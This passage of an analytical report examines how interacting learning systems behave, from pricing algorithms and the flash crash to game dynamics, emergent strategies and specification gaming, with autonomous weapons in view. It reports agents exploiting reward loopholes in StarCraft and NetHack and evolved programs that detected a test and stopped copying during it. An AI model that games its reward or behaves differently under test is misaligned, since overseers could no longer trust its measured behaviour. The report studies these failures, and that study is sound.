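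Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations as pricing software spread among them. Profit margins rose after adoption only in markets with more than one station, as *Learning to Charge More* notes. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the programs affected competition between stations, because a station with no competitor should also have gained if the software had just become better at judging what drivers would pay. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not inspect the software, so nobody knows whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

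US law generally permits high prices that arise without an agreement. In one court case, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written code to enforce them, so the collusion was between people.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down that day, fell by a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a fund manager's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while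 adding only about 200 to their holdings. Their trades raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, until an automatic five-second pause at the exchange halted the slide. The exchange's owner, CME, disputed the emphasis on the fund manager and said its orders were legitimate hedging and a small part of the day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

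### Internet routes that never settle

The internet consists of many thousands of separately owned networks. Each sends its neighbours the routes it is using and selects from the routes it receives by its own private rules. Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin showed in the 1990s that individually reasonable rules can keep a group of networks switching routes forever.

Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct line to a destination D. A prefers to send its traffic through B, perhaps because that costs less, but only if B is using its own direct line. B likewise prefers to go through C, and C through A. All three start on their direct lines.

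1. A sees that B is direct and switches to the route through B.
2. B sees that C is direct and switches to the route through C.
3. A's preferred route has now gone, so A returns to its direct line.
4. C sees that A is direct and switches to the route through A.
5. B's preferred route has gone, so B returns to its direct line.
6. A switches to the route through B again.
7. C's preferred route has gone, so C returns to its direct line.

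After step 7, the networks are back where they were after step 1, and the cycle repeats. Changing the order of the moves doesn't help, because no combination of choices satisfies all three rules at once. If A uses its direct line, C goes through A, which keeps B on its direct line, so A switches to the route through B. If A goes through B, then B must be using its direct line and C must not be. But C leaves its direct line only when A is using its own, and A is going through B.

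Any two of these networks settle if the third is absent. Without C, for instance, B keeps its direct route and A goes through B. As with Richardson's three countries, testing the members in pairs would miss the problem. Griffin and Wilfong (1999) showed that even if every network's rules are known, deciding whether the networks can settle is computationally intractable in general, although small cases like this one are simple.

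In practice, commercial incentives provide much of the stability in internet routing. Gao and Rexford (2001) proved that routes will settle if networks prefer to send traffic through their paying customers and follow related limits on which routes they pass on. The proof assumes that no network is indirectly its own customer. Each network can follow these rules without seeing other networks' routing policies, but the guarantee depends on every network following the rules.

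### Driverless cars

In the summer of 2024, residents near a San Francisco car park complained that Waymo's driverless taxis were honking at each other in the middle of the night. Waymo said the cars were programmed to honk when another vehicle came too close at low speed, to prevent collisions. This was a sensible reaction to a careless human driver on the street, but in a car park full of robotaxis manoeuvring for spaces, the cars kept setting off each other's horns. Waymo changed the software. Because it owned every car involved, it could find the cause and correct both sides of the interaction with a single update.

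Machines from different companies have also collided. TechCrunch reported that a Waymo taxi turning right in Los Angeles in December 2024 hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed while the robot was trying to get onto the pavement. A person usually supervises Serve's robots remotely when they cross a junction, so the collision probably didn't involve two fully autonomous systems.

Self-driving cars can stop as a group without having interacted. When several of Cruise's self-driving taxis blocked a San Francisco junction in June 2022, Wired reported that they had lost contact with a company server. Each would presumably have stopped even on an empty street.

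### What carries over to weapons

Wikipedia should be one of the easier places to avoid such trouble. Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, pointed out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots do not compete and all work towards the same goal under the same rules. When two bots fought, anyone could look up the edits and write to the owners, and any administrator could block a bot. The stock exchange could likewise pause trading for everyone at once. Opposing armies keep their code and logs secret, and neither would let an outsider switch off its weapons during a battle. Weapons also react much faster than Mathbot and FrescoBot, whose monthly exchanges went unnoticed for two and a half years even though the records were public.

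Physical limits restrain missiles in ways they don't restrain software. A bot can revert edits indefinitely, but a launcher with 16 missiles that fires two at each provocation is empty after eight. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second needs over a minute to cover 60 kilometres, which may give people time to notice that something is wrong. Radars and jammers, however, use no ammunition and their signals travel at the speed of light, so two of them can react to each other as quickly as trading programs do. Their reactions may then trigger missile launches.

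Tacit cooperation would be harder to reproduce. The sellers in the pricing experiments met the same rival repeatedly, could see its prices, and earned more when neither undercut the other. Two drones that meet only once cannot retaliate later, and if their rewards are zero-sum, they cannot both gain by holding fire. Patrol systems that face each other across a border every day are more like the sellers. If they kept learning and their rewards made mutual restraint worthwhile, they might settle into a truce that neither government had ordered. A software update on either side could end that truce without warning.

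Mistakes in civilian systems are also easier to reverse than those in war, where a missile strike can't be undone. Wikipedia's editors can restore a deleted reference, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

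## Do two learning systems settle down when they adapt to each other?

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied eventually stopped changing, at prices that suited both sellers. In a zero-sum game, no outcome suits both sides, because whatever one side learns to do gives the other a reason to change. The two systems may settle, cycle forever or become unpredictable, depending on how they learn and how long they remember.

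### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The earlier example of an interceptor guarding one of two heights against an attack drone is the same game, with "high" and "low" in place of heads and tails. Each cell below gives the interceptor's payoff and then the drone's.

| | Drone flies high | Drone flies low |
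|---|---|---|
| Interceptor guards high | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Interceptor guards low | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

As before, the only equilibrium is 50-50 on both sides.

Suppose that neither side knows this and that both learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards options that would have done well so far. With two options, each side applies

new odds of "high" = old odds × exp[*ε* × (payoff of high − payoff of low)]

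where the step size *ε* sets how strongly one round changes the policy. If the interceptor guards high with probability *x* and the drone flies high with probability *y*, the payoff difference is 2(2*y* − 1) for the interceptor and −2(2*x* − 1) for the drone.

Let *ε* be 0.5, and suppose the interceptor starts by guarding high 70 per cent of the time and the drone by flying high 50 per cent of the time. The drone's even split gives the interceptor no reason to change. The interceptor's bias makes the drone's expected payoff 0.8 lower for flying high than for flying low, so the drone multiplies its odds of flying high by e^−0.4, or about 0.67, and its probability of flying high falls to 40 per cent. Low flights are now more common than high ones, so the interceptor starts to guard low more often, and the drone adjusts in turn.

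| Updates by each side | Interceptor guards high | Drone flies high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 66% | 31% |
| 3 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 | 44% | 22% |
| 8 | 15% | 62% |
| 12 | 64% | 92% |
| 16 | 96% | 46% |

After 16 updates, the pair has circled the equilibrium about once, and the interceptor's bias towards the high approach has grown from 70 to 96 per cent.

### Circles and spirals

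The outward drift comes from the size of the steps. Close to the equilibrium, each update multiplies the pair's distance from it, measured in log-odds, by √(1 + *ε*²), which is about 1.12 for *ε* = 0.5. With *ε* = 0.05, one circuit takes about 126 updates and adds 17 per cent to the distance. With infinitely small steps, there is no drift and the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) stays constant. In that case, a pair that starts at 70 and 50 per cent passes through 50 and 30, 30 and 50, and 50 and 70 before returning to its starting point.

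Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this circling occurs across a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, even when the two sides use different rules from that family. In almost every case, play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. The proof assumes that learning is continuous, that both sides know exactly how well each option performed, and that every option has some probability in equilibrium. Learning can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither side randomises, for instance if flying low were safer whatever the interceptor did.

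Software learns in separate steps, so the spiral is more realistic. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that mixes all options. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung) shows that, with any constant step size, the algorithm ends up giving some options almost no probability.

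Noise has a similar effect even when learning is continuous. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025), Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos added random errors to the payoffs players observe. In any game and at any noise level, each player came close, within a finite time, to a pure strategy, which always picks the same option. Play could settle permanently only at an equilibrium of pure strategies. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so noisy learners of this kind never settle there. Because combat sensors are noisy, this result is more relevant to weapons than the perfect circle that learning follows without noise.

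### When small errors grow

A pair of systems that never settles may still be predictable. Anyone who knows both systems' rules and the starting point can calculate the whole spiral above. If the pair behaves chaotically, the forecast eventually becomes useless in practice, because even a tiny error in estimating the starting point keeps growing.

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two players who learned continuously. A tie gave one player a small bonus at the other's expense. With no bonus, every simulated path was regular. With a bonus of 0.25, three of the five starting points for which they published figures led to chaos, and with 0.5, four did. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that knowing the approximate starting point was not enough to predict which kind would follow.

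The usual measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent λ. A small gap between two paths grows on average in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where *t* is time. The largest exponent at a bonus of 0.25 was 0.049, so an error doubled about every 14 units of time. If an intelligence service knows how often a rival plays each option to within 0.1 percentage points, and its forecast becomes worthless once the error reaches 25 points, the forecast lasts ln(250)/0.049, or about 113 units. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the estimate adds only about 47 more.

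Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a related result for multiplicative weights in almost all zero-sum games, including matching pennies. They took every state consistent with an observer's estimate, described each state by the total payoff each option would have earned so far, and tracked the volume of the set. In matching pennies, one update multiplies this volume by 1 + 16*ε*²*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*). At the equilibrium, with *ε* = 0.5, the factor is 1.25. Ten updates at that rate would make the set more than nine times as large.

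The growth slows as play nears the extremes, because *x*(1 − *x*) or *y*(1 − *y*) becomes small. It must also slow eventually because one round can change the total payoffs only by a limited amount. The general theorem requires very small steps, at most 1/512 in a game with two options each. Uncertainty about total payoffs also need not mean much uncertainty about behaviour, since a drone that flies high with probability 0.99 looks much the same to the interceptor as one that does so with probability 0.999. The paper's term "chaos" is therefore technically accurate, but day-to-day behaviour is less disorderly than a reader might expect from the word. It is still hard to forecast when a nearly fixed policy will flip.

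Even where chaos dies out, the outcome can depend on details too small to measure. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes a constructed game in which starting points arbitrarily close together lead to entirely different cycles.

### Complicated games and short memories

Three options are few for a machine that can vary its speed, height, heading and radio emissions. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 options each and drew the payoffs at random. They varied three things:

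- the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated);
- memory loss *α*, the share of past experience that a player discards at each step;
- intensity of choice *β*, which determines how strongly a small advantage raises an option's probability, much as *ε* does above.

Learning tended to converge when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, play often ended in a repeating cycle or in chaos. For a given correlation, whether learning converged depended mostly on the ratio *α*/*β*. The most complicated chaos appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 with almost perfect memory, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. A player might then have almost no chance of choosing an option for a long time and suddenly become very likely to choose it. In the version published two years later,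 Galla and Farmer (2013) also identified a regime with a huge number of stable resting points. The players do settle in that regime, but an observer may be unable to predict where.

Forgetting helps the two systems settle because it pulls both back towards an even split. In matching pennies with memory loss, each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √((1 − *α*)² + *ε*²). With *ε* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.2 this factor is about 0.94, so the pair spirals inwards and halves its distance every 12 updates. At the same *ε*, any *α* above about 0.13 is enough. Forgetting resembles the restraint term in Richardson's arms race, and an owner can set it in advance. If only one side forgets, it has to forget faster to keep the pair stable.

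Chaos with many dimensions also prevents an observer from learning from experience. If the pattern is simple, the observer can look up similar moments in the past and see what followed, but when dozens of options change at once, a similar moment may never recur in any realistic amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are therefore unlearnable for every algorithm. Their simulations tested only one type of learning, so they can't establish this, and the 2013 abstract limits the conclusion to "at least for some learning algorithms".

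Learning is less likely to settle down when there are more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that in complicated games the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) reports similar behaviour in games where many players have only two options each, and again identifies memory loss and the degree of competition as the deciding factors. Both papers use random payoffs, whereas a real swarm has more structure because its members share a goal and may share a policy. These results are therefore a reason to test large groups, but they can't replace the tests.

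### The average and the path

Economists have long described learning in zero-sum games as convergent. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* explains that this refers to averages. If both sides use rules of this kind, their average policies and average payoffs come close to equilibrium, and smaller steps bring them closer. The policies themselves can still vary widely from round to round. Over the first 16 rounds of the example, the interceptor guards high 50.5 per cent of the time on average and the drone flies high 57 per cent of the time, although the interceptor's probability of guarding high ranges from 15 to 94 per cent.

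The average is of little use to a commander because the interceptor's chance of success varies so much between rounds. In those 16 rounds it picks the right height 53 per cent of the time overall, but its chance in a single round ranges from 33 to 76 per cent. If each round is a night on which ten drones attack a fuel depot, about seven get through on the worst night and two or three on the best. If the depot burns down on the worst night, good interception five nights later doesn't help. Sato and colleagues likewise note that the average payoff on their chaotic paths equals the equilibrium payoff, but that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium because its results vary less.

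Outside zero-sum games, chaos may also worsen average results. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* studies learners with largely shared interests and finds that chaos keeps them badly coordinated, with average results below equilibrium. Two armed forces that both want to avoid an accidental war also share an interest, so the reassuring result about averages in zero-sum games may not cover the case they fear most.

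### Learning rules that do settle

Some rules bring the policies themselves to equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff in the formula with twice that payoff minus the previous one, in effect extending the recent trend. If both sides use this rule with the same starting point and step size as before, the interceptor reaches 50 per cent and the drone 51 per cent after 16 updates.

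Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, examined how long two optimistic learners take to settle. In their two examples, both with *ε* = 0.2, a game with a 50-50 equilibrium converged well within 1,500 rounds, while one with a 90-10 equilibrium was much slower. They proved that the time needed can grow roughly in proportion to e^(1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This value is about 7 when δ is 0.5, 22,000 when it is 0.1 and 485 million when it is 0.05. Two optimistic learners could therefore fail to settle within any realistic campaign if one tactic is worth using only one time in twenty.

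Extragradient methods take a trial step, check how the options would perform there, then return to the starting point and use the results to take the real step. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) compares them with an optimistic method in a game whose payoffs switch back and forth between rounds. The extragradient method converged, while the optimistic one diverged exponentially. The payoffs of real weapons also change with weather, ammunition and light, so a method that converges in a fixed game may not converge in the field.

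These results also assume that both sides use the stabilising rule. If only one side does, it can slow the spiral but may not stop it. In the example, when only the drone uses the optimistic rule, the pair still moves outwards by nearly 5 per cent per update near the equilibrium, compared with 12 per cent when both use the ordinary rule.

Each side also needs to know how every option would have performed. An interceptor that guarded high and met nothing may infer that the drone flew low, but a machine with 50 options often sees only the result of the one it chose. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that the error of suitable methods can shrink by a constant factor per round when players have full information. For players who see only their own results, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) achieves an error that falls roughly as 1/*T*^(1/4) after *T* rounds, so reducing the error tenfold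 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

### Updates between missions

These results all concern systems that keep learning during the contest, but most fielded weapons appear to run frozen policies that their developers update between missions. Ukrainian investigators' findings from inside Russian drones are consistent with this but don't prove it. Two frozen policies can still form an unstable loop in flight, but neither policy will change in response until someone updates the software. Jammers that learn while they transmit would be an exception.

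The same chase can then play out across software releases. An online learner that updates ten times a second completes the 16 updates in the table in under two seconds. Rival development teams that each release a new version every two weeks would take about seven months, which leaves time to study results, withdraw a bad version or talk to the other side.

If the teams in the first example instead take turns, with the interceptor's team updating first and the drone's team responding to the new version, the spiral disappears. Under the same rule and step size, both probabilities stay between about 30 and 70 per cent, and after 13 releases by each side they are back almost exactly where they began. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that players who take turns under a different learning rule also circle the equilibrium at a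 roughly constant distance.

Taking turns helps other methods more. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, showed that it can bring average play to equilibrium at a rate of 1/*T*, while the standard guarantee for simultaneous updates is 1/√*T*. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) reports that a method based on regret converges with turn-taking, but that simultaneous updates stay away from equilibrium in a game built from rock-paper-scissors. Rival armed forces don't agree to take turns, however. If both release updates on the same day, each designed against the other's previous version, they spiral outward again.

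Developers can also make large changes at once. A team that has captured an enemy drone can retrain its interceptor to counter that version completely, perhaps with a new tactic discovered in simulation. If both teams always do this in matching pennies, the interceptor guards high, the drone switches to low, the interceptor follows, and the drone returns to high, repeating the cycle every four releases. People can cycle too. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles among human players in a laboratory. A cycle of releases is slow enough for analysts to notice, but each new version is an opponent that the other side has not tested against, and the next mission may begin before anyone has recovered a copy of it.

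## What unforeseen strategies does competitive training produce?

Two learners playing matching pennies can keep adapting to each other forever, but they can't invent new moves, because the game has only two. A team of simulated robots that can run, carry objects and block doorways has more possible behaviours than any developer could list. Most of these are useful only in response to something the opponent does.

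In competitive training, every improvement by one side changes the problem that the other has to solve. In a game of hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker gains nothing by dragging a ramp around as long as the hiders only run away. Once the hiders have walled themselves in, the seeker can use a ramp against the wall to reach them, and reinforcement learning will strengthen any chance movement that puts one there. Researchers call the resulting series of tasks an autocurriculum because the players, rather than a designer, set the tasks for each other.

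Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) add in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that self-play keeps these tasks at a suitable difficulty. An opponent of equal skill is hard but not impossible to beat, whether both players are beginners or experts.

### Simulated wrestlers

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, built four contests in a physics simulator for a four-legged body and a humanoid with 17 powered joints. In the sumo contest, two wrestlers each try to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. In a draw, both get −1,000.

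Random movements of 17 joints almost never win a wrestling match, so the researchers began by rewarding simple skills such as standing and walking. The reward at each step was

α × (skill reward) + (1 − α) × (match result, paid only at the end),

and they lowered α steadily to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, only the result counted. Across the four contests, the policies learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although many of these behaviours had no reward of their own.

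The sumo contest isn't zero-sum, because a draw carries the same penalty as a defeat. That suits wrestling, but a developer who trained patrol boats with the same reward would teach them to prefer a fight with even a tiny chance of victory to a stalemate.

Whether agents invented new strategies also depended on which opponents they trained against. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable and produced more robust policies.

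### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, also mostly at OpenAI, placed two teams in a richer environment. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

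Each game, or episode, lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying far outside the play area, but they got no points directly for using boxes or ramps.

The agents began with random behaviour and trained by self-play. Six strategies appeared in turn:

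| Round | New strategy | Training episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
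| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later (no count given) |

These totals are approximate. In a separate comparison of training speeds, the standard set-up took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth round. At that rate, 380 million episodes would take about four days.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth round to be the last. The fifth began after another 270 million episodes, about 70 per cent of the training up to that point, and until then their expectation would have seemed correct. A developer who stopped training at 200 million episodes would have delivered hiders that had a good record but no defence against a seeker on a box.

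Reward was a poor guide to the strategies the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the sixth strategy, probably because one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers tracked the strategies partly by measuring how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

The training set-up also affected how far the contest developed. Agents trained without walls reached only four rounds, and those trained without walls and with only one agent on each side reached two. Agents trained on much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth round. A rival who knew the rules of the game but not these settings could not tell which strategies the other side's agents had learned.

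### Surprises that break the physics

Building shelters and using ramps were the kind of surprise the researchers wanted, because nobody had programmed these strategies and they would work in a real room. Riding on a box wouldn't work there, because a person who stands on a box and tries to pull it along pushes back on it equally hard with their feet. In the simulator, an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved with it.

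The hiders also found errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of hiders that pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it, so the researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

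The sixth strategy is harder to classify because locking boxes is physically plausible, but it defends against an attack that only a flaw in the simulator makes possible. If these hiders were moved to a real playground, they would spend their preparation time guarding against an attack that could not happen. An exploit can therefore affect the other side's behaviour even where the exploit no longer works.

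Agents can surprise their designers without exploiting flaws in the simulated physics. In one variant of the game, seekers scored by eating food pellets, and Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders instead found a better strategy within the rules. During the preparation period, they pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

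### Crashing the opponent

An exploit can also target the opponent's software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories from researchers who breed programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best.

One story comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries searched ahead for good moves. One student instead evolved a neural network whose output format happened to allow enormous coordinates. The network evolved to win many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

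If a program stores every square and its opponent plays a million squares away both horizontally and vertically, the program must store a trillion squares. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, far more memory than any student's computer had at the time. Such programs had presumably worked well in ordinary games, where nobody had a reason to play so far from the other pieces.

This trick exploited a weakness in the opposing programs, so it would work against any program with the same weakness. Unlike riding the box, it didn't require an error in the simulated physics.

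Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, with first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. The anecdotes are good evidence that such surprises happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the editors asked for surprising results and received no uneventful ones. The editors also warn of hindsight bias. Once a reader knows about the memory problem, the crash seems easier to foresee than it was.

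### EURISKO's fleets

Competitive search had already produced unexpected winning strategies in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb and kept those that proved useful. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget and a long set of rules.

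EURISKO simulated battles between candidate fleets and used the results to alter the designs, while Lenat reviewed its work and discarded unproductive ideas. The fleet they entered won with 96 ships, nearly all of them small, slow and heavily armoured, whereas other players favoured fewer, larger and more agile ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward agility, and EURISKO won again, with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The organisers then told Lenat that another victory would end the tournament, and he stopped competing.

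Lenat, the main source on how the program worked, gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 victory and the rest to the program. The fleets worked in the tournament because EURISKO's simulated battles followed the tournament's written rules. War has no such rulebook, so a design that wins in simulation will still face conditions that the simulation's developers left out or got wrong.

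### Newer systems

Dharna and colleagues extend the older collection to reinforcement learning, language models and scientific software, with 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented. Two of the cases involve teams of agents in the computer game StarCraft II. One set of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. Because a destroyed enemy yielded no more reward, the agents learned to spare these units, let their shields recover and damage them again. In another version, agents left the area where the learning software controlled them, and the game's built-in program took over the units and fought competently.

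Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, relied on human players' expectations. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, said most French players did not attack because they thought a German fleet posed no threat. In one game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. It occupied one of his home territories, then made a series of militarily useless moves. He read these as an offer to cooperate, and it attacked when he left himself open.

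This was ordinary play within the rules, so there was no bug to fix. Dharna and colleagues note that such systems maximise the average result and leave little margin for things to go wrong, while human experts often accept a lower average for more consistent results. A machine opponent might respond to the same signals quite differently from Zijlstra, or not at all, so a gamble that had worked against people could fail badly.

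*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS laboratory, returns to hide-and-seek with agents that run on a pretrained AI model. In each game, one hider prepares the scene, then one seeker searches it. Each sees only computer-generated images from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its mistakes and adds advice to a "playbook" for the next round. The hiders had built a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers had used a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50.

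The report's abstract presents the comparison with millions of episodes as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the main text rightly makes a weaker claim. The new agents had general knowledge of tools and space from pretraining, which the 2019 agents lacked. That pretraining may also have included descriptions of the original experiment. The comparison covers only shelters and ramps, so it doesn't show whether pretrained agents would go on to discover box riding or anything new.

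The experiment adds more evidence about how quickly strategies can be developed than about how novel they are. A side that can work out a counter-strategy in a few dozen games could change its tactics between missions much faster than one that has to retrain a policy over millions of games. The playbook is also much easier to interpret than a neural network, so its owner can read it before the next mission, but an enemy who captures a copy can read it too.

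### Which exploits survive outside the simulator?

One reason not to worry about weapons is that real physics would stop the box riders, along with many other exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's simulation of it. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or put out their fireballs as they formed. The researchers who built the agent noted that such a policy fails in the actual game because it relies on situations that the simulation gets wrong.

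Other exploits have worked on real equipment. In one experiment, researchers evolved a circuit to generate a steady signal. The circuit instead used the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. It earned a near-perfect score but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

The closest parallel to a weapon is a fusion reactor in Lausanne. The AI company DeepMind trained a controller in simulation to hold the reactor's hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller succeeded on the real reactor, but it used coils intended for another purpose in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists were surprised that this worked at all and asked the team not to do it again. The developers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

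The box riders exploited a hide-and-seek simulator that allowed something impossible, so their strategy would fail in reality. The fusion controller's exploit worked in the reactor because the simulation modelled the plasma accurately, but the training did not penalize mechanical strain. More accurate physics will remove exploits of the first kind and leave many of the second. For example, a simulator might model the flight of a drone and an interceptor perfectly but leave out the housing estate below them.

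### What developers see before deployment

Developers catch many exploits. OpenAI's researchers watched their agents play and enclosed the play area, and the StarCraft developers changed the boundary to stop the built-in program from taking over. Armed forces have even stronger reasons to look for odd behaviour, and they can run trials with real aircraft and vehicles before arming them.

Yet the DeepMind team discovered the problem with the coils only when the controller was running the real reactor. Testing with one learning method may also miss a loophole that a stronger method would find. In the computer game NetHack, agents had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. Earlier methods often failed. A newer one, guided by a language model's judgement of progress, recorded a 40 per cent success rate, but its agents stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes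 hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed appearance at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success, a loophole that already existed when the earlier methods were tested.

Evolved programs have even behaved differently when tested. Dharna and colleagues recount an older experiment in which researchers tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. This required no understanding of the test, since selection removed the programs that copied faster during it.

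The harder problem for opposing weapons is behavior that looks harmless until a rival's system reacts to it. Programmers wrote such behavior into the two patrol boats that fired on each other, but self-play can also produce it. Suppose an interceptor trains against copies of itself that always turn away when a targeting radar locks on to them. It learns to lock on to everything it meets, because this clears the sky without using a missile. As with the boats, trials against silent targets would not reveal the danger.

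The example is invented, and none of the experiments above involved a weapon, but the tic-tac-toe player had a habit of this kind. Its distant opening move would have been a wasted turn against a program that stored only the occupied squares, and a tester who used only such programs would have judged it a weak player. Training against a wide range of opponents makes it more likely that someone will notice such a habit. Older versions of the same policy are a limited substitute because they may share its reactions, whereas an enemy's system has learned from different opponents.

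## How do trained systems fare against unfamiliar opponents?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets better at whatever its training opponents make it practise. If no opponent flies underneath an interceptor in training, the interceptor earns no reward for watching the space below it. It can win nearly every practice duel and still lose to a drone that approaches from below.

### Exploitability

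A program can do well against the opponents it trained with and still lose to a new one. Suppose the members of a rock-paper-scissors club choose scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each, and a win counts as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A program that trains against them will learn to play rock every time, because rock earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, more than any other choice. A newcomer who always plays paper will then beat it in every round.

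The exploitability of a policy π is how much more an ideal opponent would earn against it than in equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*

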